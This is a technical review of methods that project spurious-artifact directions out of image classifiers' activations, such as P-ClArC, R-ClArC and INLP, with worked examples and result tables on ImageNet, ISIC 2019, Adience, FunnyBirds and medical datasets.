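For ImageNet, ISIC 2019 and a dataset of faces, Anders and colleagues simulated the artifact inside the network, because an artifact such as a mannequin head is harder to add to a photograph than a colour is. They added the artifact's CAV to the activations of every image, checked how the predictions changed, and then applied P-ClArC.

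On ImageNet they used a pretrained VGG-16 and 100 classes, and tested the edit at the input (layer 0), layer 4 and layer 10. They divided each image's logits by the largest absolute value, so that all scores lay between −1 and 1. Here are the average scores for the mannequin heads that accompany stoles, at layer 4:

| | Unedited model | CAV added | CAV added, then projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
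| True class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Stole | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

Adding the CAV made the model favour "stole" over the true class on average, and the projection reversed this. On activations without the added CAV, the projection changed average scores by at most 0.03, both for mannequin heads and for the laptop lid that recurs in the laptop class.

For ISIC 2019, the researchers trained a VGG-16 that reached 82.15% accuracy on held-out images. They had no labels for the official test set, so they ran the projection test on the training images. The table gives the average probabilities for the true class and for melanocytic nevus, the class with the band-aids.

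| Layer | Class | Unedited model | CAV added | CAV added, then projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 0 | Nevus | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | True class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 10 | Nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The true-class averages apparently exclude nevi. About half of the images are nevi, so a model that gives "nevus" an average probability of 0.94 must classify most of them correctly, and its average true-class probability over all images could not be as low as 0.11.

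The recovery at layer 4, from 0.30 to 0.96, looks like nearly complete removal of the artifact. But the vector that the researchers added is the same one that the edit projects out. For any number $c$,

$$h(a+cv)=a+cv-vv^\top(a+cv-z)=h(a).$$

The projection cancels the added vector exactly, as it would for any $v$ of length 1, including one unrelated to band-aids. The score after projection is therefore the score that the edited model gives to the original activations. It measures how little the edit disturbs the model on these images and does not measure whether band-aids still affect the predictions.

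Anders and colleagues may have used a slightly different procedure. They mention mixing the activations and the CAV in equal parts, which could also shrink the rest of the activation. The projection would still cancel the part along $v$, so any difference would come from the shrinking.

Adding the layer 0 CAV lowered the probability of "nevus" from 0.51 to 0.00, although a band-aid should raise it. The CAV was therefore not a usable description of the artifact, yet projecting it out still raised the true-class probability from 0.38 to 0.83.

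Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery isn't sufficient evidence and add two checks. One tests whether adding the CAV makes the model favour the artifact's class. At layers 4 and 10 it did, raising the average probability of "nevus" to 0.94. So the model uses the direction as evidence for a nevus, but the direction could represent some other feature of nevi.

The other check compares heatmaps before and after the edit on images with real artifacts. The ISIC 2019 examples are three nevi with band-aids. Editing at layer 10 reduced the relevance of the band-aids and increased that of the lesions. Editing at layer 4 often reduced the relevance of the lesions too. In the projection test, the probabilities had recovered to the same values with either layer, so that test did not detect the difference in edit quality that is visible in the heatmaps.

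The ImageNet heatmaps show similar differences. Projecting out the CAV for rounded picture corners at layer 4 reduced the relevance of the corners. At layer 10, it mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole that appears in the same pictures, and the corners became more relevant. For swimming trunks, the edit at layer 10 moved relevance from the men's upper bodies to the trunks. These images are a better indication that the edit affected the intended feature, but they are selected examples and don't measure how many predictions it corrected.

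### Shirt collars in photographs of faces

The last experiment used Adience, a collection of face photographs with gender labels. Shirt collars are common in the images labelled male and rare in those labelled female, so a model can use them as a shortcut. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 that classified 94.02% of the test images correctly. They computed the collar's CAV from hand-picked photographs of men with and without collars.

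Adding the CAV at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. The projection then lowered it to 0.40, which is 0.11 below the original value. Anders and colleagues suggest that the model may depend strongly on collars, or that the CAV also includes other features common among men in the dataset. The heatmaps support the second explanation, because uncovered ears lost relevance along with the collars. They also show that the CAV worked less well on women, responding to the outline of long hair in one image and to a pearl necklace in another.

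The researchers also counted how the edit changed predictions on the original test photographs:

| Layer | Label | Wrong predictions corrected | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Male | 15.7% | 0.7% |
| 0 | Female | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | Male | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | Female | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | Male | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | Female | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The percentages in the middle column are larger, but they apply to few errors. The model was already right about 94% of the images, and the edit lowered overall accuracy because it lost more correct predictions than it gained. Some loss is expected if the edit removes a cue that usually gives the right answer on this test set. The highest correction rates were at layer 0, where the CAV didn't favour "male", so a high rate is poor evidence that the edit removed the collar.

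Women lost a larger share of their correct predictions than men at every layer, which is also odd, since the edit was supposed to stop the model from using collars as evidence for "male". The reference point may be part of the reason. Anders and colleagues took the CAV's examples from men, so the clean average presumably describes men without collars. If most women have lower activations than these men along the CAV, the edit raises their activations to the men's average and makes the model more likely to classify them as male.

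## Why removing an artifact can lower accuracy on clean data

Projecting out an artifact's direction can turn correct predictions into wrong ones, even for images that never contained the artifact. There are four possible causes:

- The artifact pointed to the right answer. If the test images share the training data's bias, a model that ignores the artifact loses useful evidence.
- The direction overlaps with features that the task needs, so the edit removes part of them too.
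- The edit produces activations that the later layers never received in training.
- The artifact is valid evidence for another class, as stripes are for zebras.

A better CAV helps only with the overlap, and only if the overlap comes from an estimation error.

### Losing evidence that was correct

If the direction is accurate and clean inputs don't vary along it, the projection leaves images without the artifact unchanged, so lost evidence can only affect images that contain the artifact. Those images still count toward the "clean" accuracy when researchers use the unaltered test set as the clean one.

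For example, painting out the colour patches beside skin lesions in benign images lowered specificity by about 21 points. About 41% of all images in the downloaded dataset had a patch, so on a test set with the same mix, even a perfect edit would lower overall accuracy by nearly nine points. That loss is expected when a classifier stops using the patch and doesn't mean that the edit damaged anything else.

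Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature adds no information. In their linear model, the valid features $u$ determine both the target, $y=\theta^\top u$, and the spurious feature, $s=\beta^\top u$. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

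Suppose $\theta=(2,2)$ and $\beta=(1,\alpha)$, and the only training example is $u=(1,0)$, with $s=1$ and $y=2$. Without $s$, the model learns the weights $(2,0)$. With $s$, it learns $(1,0)$ and a weight of 1 on $s$, because that lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. Since $s=u_1+\alpha u_2$, the model with $s$ predicts $2u_1+\alpha u_2$, while the correct answer is $2u_1+2u_2$.

The training example contains no information about $u_2$. The model without $s$ gives it a weight of 0, and the model with $s$ gives it a weight of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, $\alpha$ is closer than 0 to the correct weight of 2, so removing $s$ increases the error.

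In general, let $\Pi$ project onto the directions that the training examples cover, and let $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$ for the test group. With $M=(I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)$, the difference in squared error is

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{with }s}-\mathrm{Err}_{\text{without }s}=\hat w^2\,\beta^\top M\beta-2\hat w\,\theta^\top M\beta,\qquad \hat w=\frac{\theta^\top\Pi\beta}{1+\beta^\top\Pi\beta}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight the model learns for $s$. The result depends on the test group through $\Sigma$, so removing $s$ can help one group and hurt another. For example, if $\theta=(2,2,2)$, $\beta=(1,2,-2)$ and the training example is $(1,0,0)$, the model with $s$ has effective weights $(2,2,-2)$ and the model without it has $(2,0,0)$. Removing $s$ therefore hurts a group that varies mainly in the second feature and helps one that varies mainly in the third.

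Khani and Liang found similar differences in small neural networks. They trained one network on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick. The spurious feature was a label for earrings, which they either gave to the network or left out. Leaving it out was a mild form of removal, because the photograph still showed any earrings.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it |
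|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but it rose by almost 26 points in the worst group and fell by 11 points among people with both lipstick and earrings. Khani and Liang attribute the overall loss to how training selects among models that fit the training data perfectly. But earrings and lipstick also go together in the test images, so some of the loss may come simply from removing useful evidence. In a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

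These results compare two models trained separately, whereas P-ClArC keeps the weights of the model that learned the shortcut, which can make the loss larger. In the example with one training image, holding $s$ constant leaves the valid feature $u_1$ with a weight of 1, which is too small because $s$ supplied the rest. A model trained without $s$ would give $u_1$ the correct weight of 2.

They also found, in an example with two spurious features, that training without one of them raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. Editing a trained model can't do this, because the learned weights stay as they are. The uneven effect on groups probably does carry over, since images in which the artifact pointed to the right answer lose evidence whether the model is retrained or edited.

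### A tilted direction

The worked example in the previous section had a head with weights $w=(0.8,1)$ and a clean average of $z=(0,0)$. The artifact affected only unit 1, and the edit projected out exactly that direction. Now suppose the CAV is $v=(0.8,0.6)$, which is about 37 degrees off and includes some of the valid evidence in unit 2. Since $w^\top v=1.24$, folding the edit into the head gives

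$$w'=(0.8,\,1)-1.24\,(0.8,\,0.6)=(-0.192,\,0.256).$$

The table compares the logits.

| Input | Unedited | $v=(1,0)$ | $v=(0.8,0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.256 |
| Clean negative (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −0.256 |
| Positive with artifact (3, 1) | 3.4 | 1 | −0.32 |
| Negative with artifact (3, −1) | 1.4 | −1 | −0.832 |

With the tilted direction, the edit still corrects the negative input with the artifact, but the edited model misclassifies the positive one, which the unedited model got right. The weight on unit 1 is now negative, so the artifact counts as evidence against the positive class. A test that used only negative images with the artifact would miss this error and make the edit look successful.

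The clean inputs' scores keep the correct sign but shrink to about a quarter of their original size, so a small bias can change the prediction. With a bias of −0.5, the logit of the clean positive input falls from 0.5 to −0.244.

The reference point $z$ also affects which clean inputs are harmed. If $z$ is the clean positive input $(0,1)$ instead of the average over both classes, that input keeps its logit of 1, but the logit of the clean negative input rises to $-0.256+1.24\times0.6=0.488$, so the model misclassifies it. Taking the reference point from one class can therefore preserve accuracy on that class while lowering it on the others.

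So far, the tilt was an estimation error, because the artifact's true effect was $(1,0)$. If the network instead represents the artifact along $(0.8,0.6)$, the CAV is correct and the overlap is real. Adding an artifact of strength 3 to the clean positive input then gives $(2.4,2.8)$. The edit lowers its logit to 0.256, the same as for the edited clean input, so the artifact no longer has an effect and the prediction is correct. But clean inputs lose just as much as before, so we can't tell from clean accuracy alone whether a better CAV would help.

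### Overlap in trained networks

Bareeva and colleagues plotted the activations of 500 random clean images along pattern-CAVs fitted to generated pairs to check how much clean inputs vary along an artifact's direction. In a ResNet18 trained on the backdoor version of FunnyBirds, the clean images varied considerably along the CAV for the green box, and clean birds of class 1 had especially high values.

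Birds with a box were labelled class 1 in the training data, so the network apparently represents the box partly as "class 1". Projecting out the box therefore moves ordinary class 1 birds towards class 0. After P-ClArC, this network classified fewer than half of the clean birds correctly.

In ISIC 2019, clean images with pale skin or white patches also had high values along the CAV for light reflections, presumably because these features resemble reflections. The edit therefore suppresses them too, even though they could matter for the diagnosis.

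The researchers also computed the cosine similarity between each artifact's CAV and the mean feature direction of each class. For an EfficientNet-B0 trained on the shortcut version of FunnyBirds, with ten artifacts and ten classes, the cosines ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, and 36 of the 100 had an absolute value of at least 0.5. Projecting out a CAV with a cosine of 0.90 shortens the class direction to 44% of its original length.

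The artifacts appeared only with class 0, but the cosine of 0.90 was with class 2, so a developer who checks only the artifact's own class can miss the largest overlap. Removing all ten artifacts lowered this network's accuracy on clean birds from 86.6% to 10.7%, about chance level.

A large cosine alone doesn't determine how much accuracy drops, since the head may barely rely on the direction. These datasets are also severe tests, because one contains a deliberate backdoor and the other requires removing ten directions at once.

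The edits that Anders and colleagues tested did much less damage. Each one projected out a single SVM direction, which tends to disturb clean inputs little but may also leave much of the artifact in place.

Removing even a single artifact can lower accuracy on clean data. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports a significant drop after P-ClArC removed one timestamp artifact with an ordinary CAV. Separating the CAV from other concepts before the projection can reduce this loss.

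Image generators show a similar trade-off. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), erasing a concept does more damage when the erasure is stronger and when the concept overlaps more with others. With some methods for erasing "horse", the generator still drew horses when the prompt mentioned a jockey, saddle or racetrack. Methods that suppressed these horses visibly degraded pictures of donkeys and zebras. This is only an analogy for classifiers, since a classifier has to tell its classes apart but doesn't have to draw them in detail as a generator does.

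### When the classifier for the artifact uses task features

A CAV obtained from a classifier can overlap with the task features even if the network stores them and the artifact in separate units. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. In their setting, the concept's own features are enough to detect it with 100% accuracy, but the classifier still gives weight to task features if those also separate the examples nearest the boundary.

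For example, suppose unit 1 carries the task feature and unit 2 the concept. Four inputs cover all combinations of the two labels:

| Task label | Concept label | Activation | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| − | − | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| − | + | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| + | − | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

Unit 2 alone separates the concept labels, with a margin of 1. The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ also separates them, with a larger margin of about 1.41, so an SVM selects it. The last column shows the activations after the edit projects out that direction. The two inputs whose labels agree now have identical activations, so no head can distinguish them.

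The edit also mixes the two features, so unit 1 becomes half the old task feature minus half the old concept feature. A head that used only unit 1 did not depend on the concept before the edit, but now it does.

The proof shows that tilting the clean classifier slightly increases its margin. A tilt by a small angle $\varphi$ reduces the concept's contribution by a fraction of about $\varphi^2/2$, while the task feature's contribution grows in proportion to $\varphi$, so the gain exceeds the loss when the angle is small enough. Only the examples nearest the boundary have to show the correlation, because those further away can move slightly closer without reducing the margin.

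Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out its weight vector, and repeats both steps until no such classifier can detect the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection already mixes or damages the task features, and that later projections can't undo this. Removing each new direction also shortens the activations, so enough steps can erase them entirely.

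One study tested INLP on four text datasets. In one, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The task classifiers were trained only on examples with one value of the concept, so the concept could not help them predict the label. An ideal removal method would leave such a classifier's predictions unchanged.

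They also varied $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the task and concept labels agree. A value of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means the labels always agree. On the contradiction task, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every tested $\kappa$ except 0.5. On two datasets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% for the correlated versions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a synthetic dataset, accuracy also eventually fell to 50%, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

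Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In the synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. With $\kappa=0.8$, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. At that point, INLP had made the classifier depend on length, which it had ignored before the removal. Changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25%.

The first step of INLP is the same projection as P-ClArC with a classifier's weights as the CAV, except that INLP sets the component along that direction to zero instead of to the clean average. The mixing result therefore applies to P-ClArC, at least when the head is linear. The collapse to random guessing is less relevant because P-ClArC normally removes only one direction per artifact, but it becomes more relevant when removing ten artifacts.

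The proof doesn't cover pattern-CAVs because they don't maximise a margin, but correlated labels tilt them too. If the task and concept features are both ±1 and both labels are balanced, the pattern-CAV points along $(2\kappa-1,\,1)$. At $\kappa=0.8$, it is 31 degrees away from the concept direction. The tilt disappears at $\kappa=0.5$, which is the value given by pairs of images that differ only in the artifact.

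Delzer and Bender argue that even without paired images, the CAV won't capture valid features as long as the images with and without the artifact both represent the class well. This seems reasonable if the CAV is a difference of means, but it may be too optimistic if the CAV comes from a maximum-margin classifier. That classifier depends on the few images nearest the boundary, which can have a correlation that the full sets don't.

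### Activations the later layers never saw

In the tilted example, the edit changes the clean positive input from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.48,0.64)$. If the edit comes directly after a ReLU, unit 1 was never negative during training. A linear head handles a negative value like any other, but the training data did not determine how a nonlinear head should respond to one.

Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the shift with three-dimensional data and a small neural network. They placed clean points of class 1 around $(0,8,0)$ and points of class 2 around $(6,1,1)$. Class 1 also had two artifacts, with points around $(1,8,8)$ and $(1,1,8)$. P-ClArC pushed many class 2 points across the decision boundary, although class 2 had no artifacts.

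This happens partly because the second artifact changes the second coordinate, which also separates the two classes. The artifact lowers it from 8, its value at the clean class 1 points, to 1. If those clean points serve as the baseline for both artifacts, the projection moves the centre of class 2 from $(6,1,1)$ to about $(5.8,8.0,-0.7)$. The network had hardly any training data near this centre, whose second coordinate now matches class 1.

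Overlap and unfamiliar activations occur together in this example and in the experiments on real networks. Retraining only the head on edited activations would help to separate their effects. If accuracy recovers, the information was still there and the old head couldn't use it; otherwise, the edit probably removed it.

Kumar and colleagues retrained the task classifier after every projection, and accuracy still fell in a similar way, so lost information was probably the main problem in their experiments. However, their classifier head was a single linear layer. Unfamiliar activations could matter more if the edit comes early in a deep image network, where many nonlinear layers follow.

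### Stripes on hurdles and zebras

For the model that recognises horses by striped hurdles, projection can lower accuracy even if the CAV represents only stripes. Suppose the reference point comes from horses without hurdles. P-ClArC then gives every zebra the same stripe value as those horses, which removes the best evidence for telling the two animals apart.

A more accurate CAV can't fix this, because the CAV is already correct. If the head is a single linear layer, developers could apply the edit only to the weights of the "horse" output, not the "zebra" output. In an earlier layer, both classes depend on the same activations, so developers have to apply the edit to some inputs and not others.

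## Correcting only the inputs that need it

R-ClArC (Reactive Class Artifact Compensation) projects out an artifact's direction only for inputs that meet a condition. For example, if the condition is that the model predicts "horse", the method removes the stripe signal from a photograph of a horse behind a striped hurdle but leaves it in a photograph that the model recognises as a zebra. Bareeva and colleagues developed the method because P-ClArC did so much damage to clean inputs.

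### How the method works

For each input, R-ClArC takes four steps:

1. Run the model and keep the activation of the chosen layer.
2. Test the condition for every known artifact and list the artifacts for which it holds.
3. If the list is empty, return the original prediction.
4. Otherwise, project the listed artifacts' CAVs out of the stored activation and run the later layers again.

With $r(x)$ as the list for input $x$, the edit is

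$$h_r(a(x))=\begin{cases}h(a(x);\,r(x)) & \text{if } r(x)\neq\emptyset\\ a(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the joint projection for several artifacts. If an image meets the conditions for a band-aid and a ruler but not for a reflection, the edit removes only the band-aid and ruler directions. Ten artifacts allow 1,023 different non-empty lists, so it is easier to compute the projection when an input needs it than to prepare a separate model for each list.

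The table applies two conditions to the earlier example with the tilted CAV, assuming that the artifact favours the positive class and the detector makes no mistakes.

| Input | Unedited | Always edited | Edited if predicted positive | Edited if artifact detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | 1 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 1 |
| Clean negative | −1 | −0.256 | −1 | −1 |
| Positive with artifact | 3.4 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
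| Negative with artifact | 1.4 | −0.832 | −0.832 | −0.832 |

The detector protects both clean inputs. Neither condition helps the positive input with the artifact, because a condition only determines when the edit is applied and doesn't improve the edit itself.

### Choosing a condition

Bareeva and colleagues list five possible conditions:

| Condition | What developers need | Extra work per input |
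|---|---|---|
| The model predicts a certain class | A list of the classes each artifact favours | A second run of the later layers |
| The artifact is present | A detector for each artifact | A small classifier per artifact |
| The artifact is relevant to the prediction | An attribution method and a threshold | A backward pass |
| The model uses a known bad strategy | Groups of earlier predictions, with the bad groups marked | Usually a backward pass, then a comparison with the groups |
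| An expert asks for the correction | Someone who knows the task | Human inspection |

The simplest condition for applying the correction is the predicted class, but it is only available after a full run, so correcting the input takes a second run. A detector at the same layer as the edit avoids this because its result is available before the later layers run. The detector can use a filter-CAV, since it only has to recognise the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues used SVMs for detection and pattern-CAVs for removal.

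Testing for relevance would leave an image uncorrected if it contains a band-aid that the model ignores. The test takes more computation, and its reliability depends on how reliable the heatmap is.

A strategy condition requires a group of predictions that clearly depends on the artifact. In their 2025 medical experiments, Pahde and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering a class's examples according to which units contributed to the prediction. This worked well for heart recordings in which they had added noise to half of one class's examples, where one group centred on the noise and covered half of the test recordings. For a vision transformer trained on endoscopy images with timestamps, no group centred on the timestamp, so a strategy condition would have had nothing to trigger it, even though adding timestamps to every test image lowered the model's accuracy from 93% to 42%.

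An expert can take all of this information into account, but inspecting every prediction is only practical where a person reviews each case anyway.

### Results on rendered birds

Bareeva and colleagues tested the class condition, the artifact condition and a combination that requires both. They edited the activations after the last convolutional layer, using pattern-CAVs fitted to generated pairs.

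In the backdoor version of FunnyBirds, a third of the class 0 training birds had the green box and were falsely labeled class 1. In the shortcut version, half of the class 0 training birds appeared with one to ten of the background objects. The class condition was met when the classifier predicted class 1 for the backdoor and class 0 for the shortcuts. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Edit | Backdoor: clean accuracy | Backdoor: accuracy with box | Backdoor: artifact relevance | Shortcuts: clean accuracy | Shortcuts: accuracy with objects | Shortcuts: artifact relevance |
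|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 98.8 | 12.1 | 28.6 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 5.2 |
| | P-ClArC | 40.1 | 100.0 | 17.9 | 3.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 40.1 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 3.8 |
| | R-ClArC, artifact | 97.6 | 97.0 | 18.0 | 92.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 97.6 | 97.0 | 18.4 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 3.8 |
| VGG16 | None | 98.8 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 5.2 |
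| | P-ClArC | 59.9 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 4.6 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 98.8 | 27.3 | 11.3 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 4.4 |
| | R-ClArC, artifact | 95.2 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 4.4 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 98.8 | 27.3 | 11.3 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 4.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 99.4 | 6.1 | 37.0 | 86.6 | 97.0 | 4.0 |
| | P-ClArC | 91.6 | 3.0 | 24.8 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 99.4 | 6.1 | 24.9 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
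| | R-ClArC, artifact | 99.4 | 3.0 | 24.8 | 82.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 99.4 | 6.1 | 24.9 | 83.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The best result is for ResNet18 with the backdoor. Under the artifact condition, accuracy on birds with the box rises from 12.1% to 97.0%, and clean accuracy falls by only 1.2 points. The class condition doesn't help this network.

A likely explanation is that P-ClArC makes ResNet18 assign every bird to class 0. The percentages fit a test set with 67 clean birds of class 0, 100 clean birds of class 1, and 33 birds with the box, all of class 0. A network that always predicts class 0 would correctly classify 67 of the 167 clean birds (40.1%) and all 33 birds with the box. Under the class condition, the edit applies to every bird that the network assigns to class 1, which are the birds it harms.

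This also makes the best result less convincing. If the edit always leads to class 0, the artifact condition is equivalent to answering "class 0" whenever the detector finds a box. This works here because every test bird with a box belongs to class 0. A fair test would also include class 1 birds with a box, which the edited network would probably misclassify.

In VGG16 the projection seems, for unclear reasons, to have the opposite effect and assign every bird to class 1, which would give 100 of 167 clean birds right, or 59.9%. The class condition edits only birds that the network already assigns to class 1. It therefore changes no predictions, and accuracy on birds with the box stays at the uncorrected 27.3%. The combined condition has the same accuracy, yet artifact relevance falls by half, from 22.7% to 11.3%. Someone who checked only clean accuracy and heatmaps would think the correction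 had worked.

The artifact condition makes VGG16 worse because it sends birds with a detected box to class 1. EfficientNet-B0's backdoor also remains after every version of the edit, although its artifact relevance drops by about a third.

With the ten shortcuts, P-ClArC leaves ResNet18 with 3.6% accuracy on clean birds, again about what it would get by always answering "class 0". The combined condition restores this to 93.3%, probably without changing any of the original predictions. Accuracy on birds with the objects stays at 100%, so the only sign of suppression is the fall in artifact relevance from 5.2% to 3.8%.

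For EfficientNet-B0, the combined condition keeps 83.4% clean accuracy, but accuracy on class 0 birds with the objects drops from 97.0% to 1.5%. Few of the clean birds belong to class 0, so clean accuracy hardly reflects the network's near-total failure on that class.

### Results on skin lesions

For ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues removed band-aids, skin markers and reflections. Their class condition linked band-aids and markers to nevi, and markers and reflections to benign keratosis, another harmless growth. They tested the networks on the original images and on a poisoned set with a reflection pasted into every image.

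| Network | Edit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with natural artifacts | Accuracy on poisoned set | Relevance, original images | Relevance, poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 83.3 | 80.4 | 50.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| | P-ClArC | 61.0 | 80.4 | 45.1 | 8.2 | 19.0 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 83.3 | 80.4 | 59.5 | 8.3 | 19.1 |
| | R-ClArC, artifact | 83.0 | 82.1 | 46.2 | 8.6 | 22.1 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 83.0 | 80.4 | 50.3 | 8.6 | 21.9 |
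| VGG16 | None | 79.5 | 78.6 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 46.3 |
| | P-ClArC | 63.8 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 15.1 | 21.1 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 78.2 | 78.6 | 47.7 | 14.5 | 27.2 |
| | R-ClArC, artifact | 79.2 | 82.1 | 27.6 | 17.0 | 38.6 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 79.2 | 83.9 | 27.4 | 17.2 | 38.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 85.3 | 83.9 | 57.9 | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| | P-ClArC | 51.5 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 9.9 | 19.4 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 78.6 | 58.9 | 65.7 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
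| | R-ClArC, artifact | 83.5 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 9.7 | 18.4 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 84.4 | 58.9 | 63.0 | 9.5 | 17.7 |

On clean images, the combined condition stays within one point of the unedited networks' accuracy, whereas P-ClArC loses between 16 and 34 points. The largest loss is in EfficientNet-B0, which falls to 51.5%. About half of the lesions are nevi, so a network could reach that accuracy by calling every lesion a nevus and missing every cancer. P-ClArC also lowers EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the eight classes, from 82.0% to 8.5%. A network that always answers "nevus" would get exactly the same F1 score.

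Conditions that rarely trigger an edit have an advantage on clean accuracy, so the poisoned set matters more for judging suppression. On the poisoned set, the combined condition barely changes ResNet18's accuracy (50.3% against 50.1% unedited) and raises VGG16's only to 27.4%, compared with 56.8% for plain P-ClArC. The artifact condition lowers ResNet18's accuracy to 46.2%, although Bareeva and colleagues write that R-ClArC consistently beats the unedited networks on this set.

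The class condition does best on the poisoned set for ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. It may also be the better choice for VGG16, where its F1 score is higher than P-ClArC's (32.1% against 24.3%). P-ClArC's accuracy is nine points higher there, but some of that accuracy probably comes from over-predicting the common classes.

### When the condition is wrong

A rough calculation shows how often the detector missed the pasted reflections. If a condition holds for a random share $s$ of the inputs, accuracy should be

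$$A_{\text{reactive}}=A_{\text{unedited}}+s\,(A_{\text{always edited}}-A_{\text{unedited}}).$$

For VGG16 on the poisoned set, the values 27.6, 20.1 and 56.8 give $s\approx0.2$, and the same calculation with artifact relevance gives about 0.3. So the detector apparently triggered a correction for only about 20% to 30% of the images, although every image had a reflection. The estimate is crude because P-ClArC always removes three directions, while the artifact condition removes only those it detects.

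On held-out images, this detector was 93.4% accurate. Part of the difference may come from the training examples, which were natural reflections instead of pasted ones. Overall accuracy can also hide missed artifacts. With five clean images for every image with a reflection, a detector could miss 40% of the reflections and still be 93.4% accurate.

False alarms expose clean inputs to the edit, and they matter most when the artifact is rare. If 1% of images contain the artifact and the detector finds them all but also flags 3% of the others, about three quarters of the edited images never contained it.

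A class condition fails when an artifact leads to a class that is not on that artifact's list. If a reflection causes VGG16 to predict "nevus", the class condition removes the band-aid and marker directions but not the reflection direction. Artifacts that lower a class's score are especially hard to cover. A band-aid that lowers the melanoma score may lead to any of the other seven predictions, depending on the lesion.

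Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms, but if either one wrongly fails, the artifact stays in place. This tradeoff makes sense when the edit is harmful and the artifact is weak. It is risky for a deliberate backdoor, because the attacker benefits from every missed detection.

Even if a condition selects exactly the right inputs, correcting them can lower accuracy. Among the ISIC images with natural artifacts, the combined condition lowers EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 83.9% to 58.9%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since the artifacts usually accompany the correct class. The set is also small, probably 56 images judging by the percentages. At that size, EfficientNet-B0 loses 14 correct predictions, and the gains for the other two networks amount to at most three images.

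### Medical images with one inserted artifact

Reactive correction worked much better in Pahde and colleagues' experiments. They inserted one artifact per dataset into images of one class: a black circle like a microscope's edge in ISIC 2019, a timestamp in HyperKvasir (endoscopy images), and extra brightness in CheXpert (chest X-rays). For the poisoned tests, they added the artifact to images of all classes, so an edited model couldn't succeed by always predicting the same class. Each cell gives accuracy on the clean set, then on the poisoned set, in per cent.

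| Network | Dataset | Unedited | P-ClArC | Reactive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ISIC 2019 | 85 / 25 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 |
| VGG16 | HyperKvasir | 97 / 67 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 |
| VGG16 | CheXpert | 83 / 53 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| ResNet50 | ISIC 2019 | 87 / 28 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 |
| ResNet50 | HyperKvasir | 97 / 62 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
| ResNet50 | CheXpert | 81 / 44 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 |

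The reactive version keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy and matches P-ClArC on the poisoned sets, so almost every input that needed correction must have met the condition. Inserted artifacts look much the same in training and test images, which makes them easier to detect than natural band-aids. Where the artifact could be located, both methods reduced its relevance by about the same amount. In VGG16, both reduced it from 45% to 21% for the black circle and from 26% to 7% for the timestamp.

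The ISIC networks still lose over 20 points when the circle is present. The condition can't recover those points, because the edit either leaves part of the artifact or removes useful information with it.
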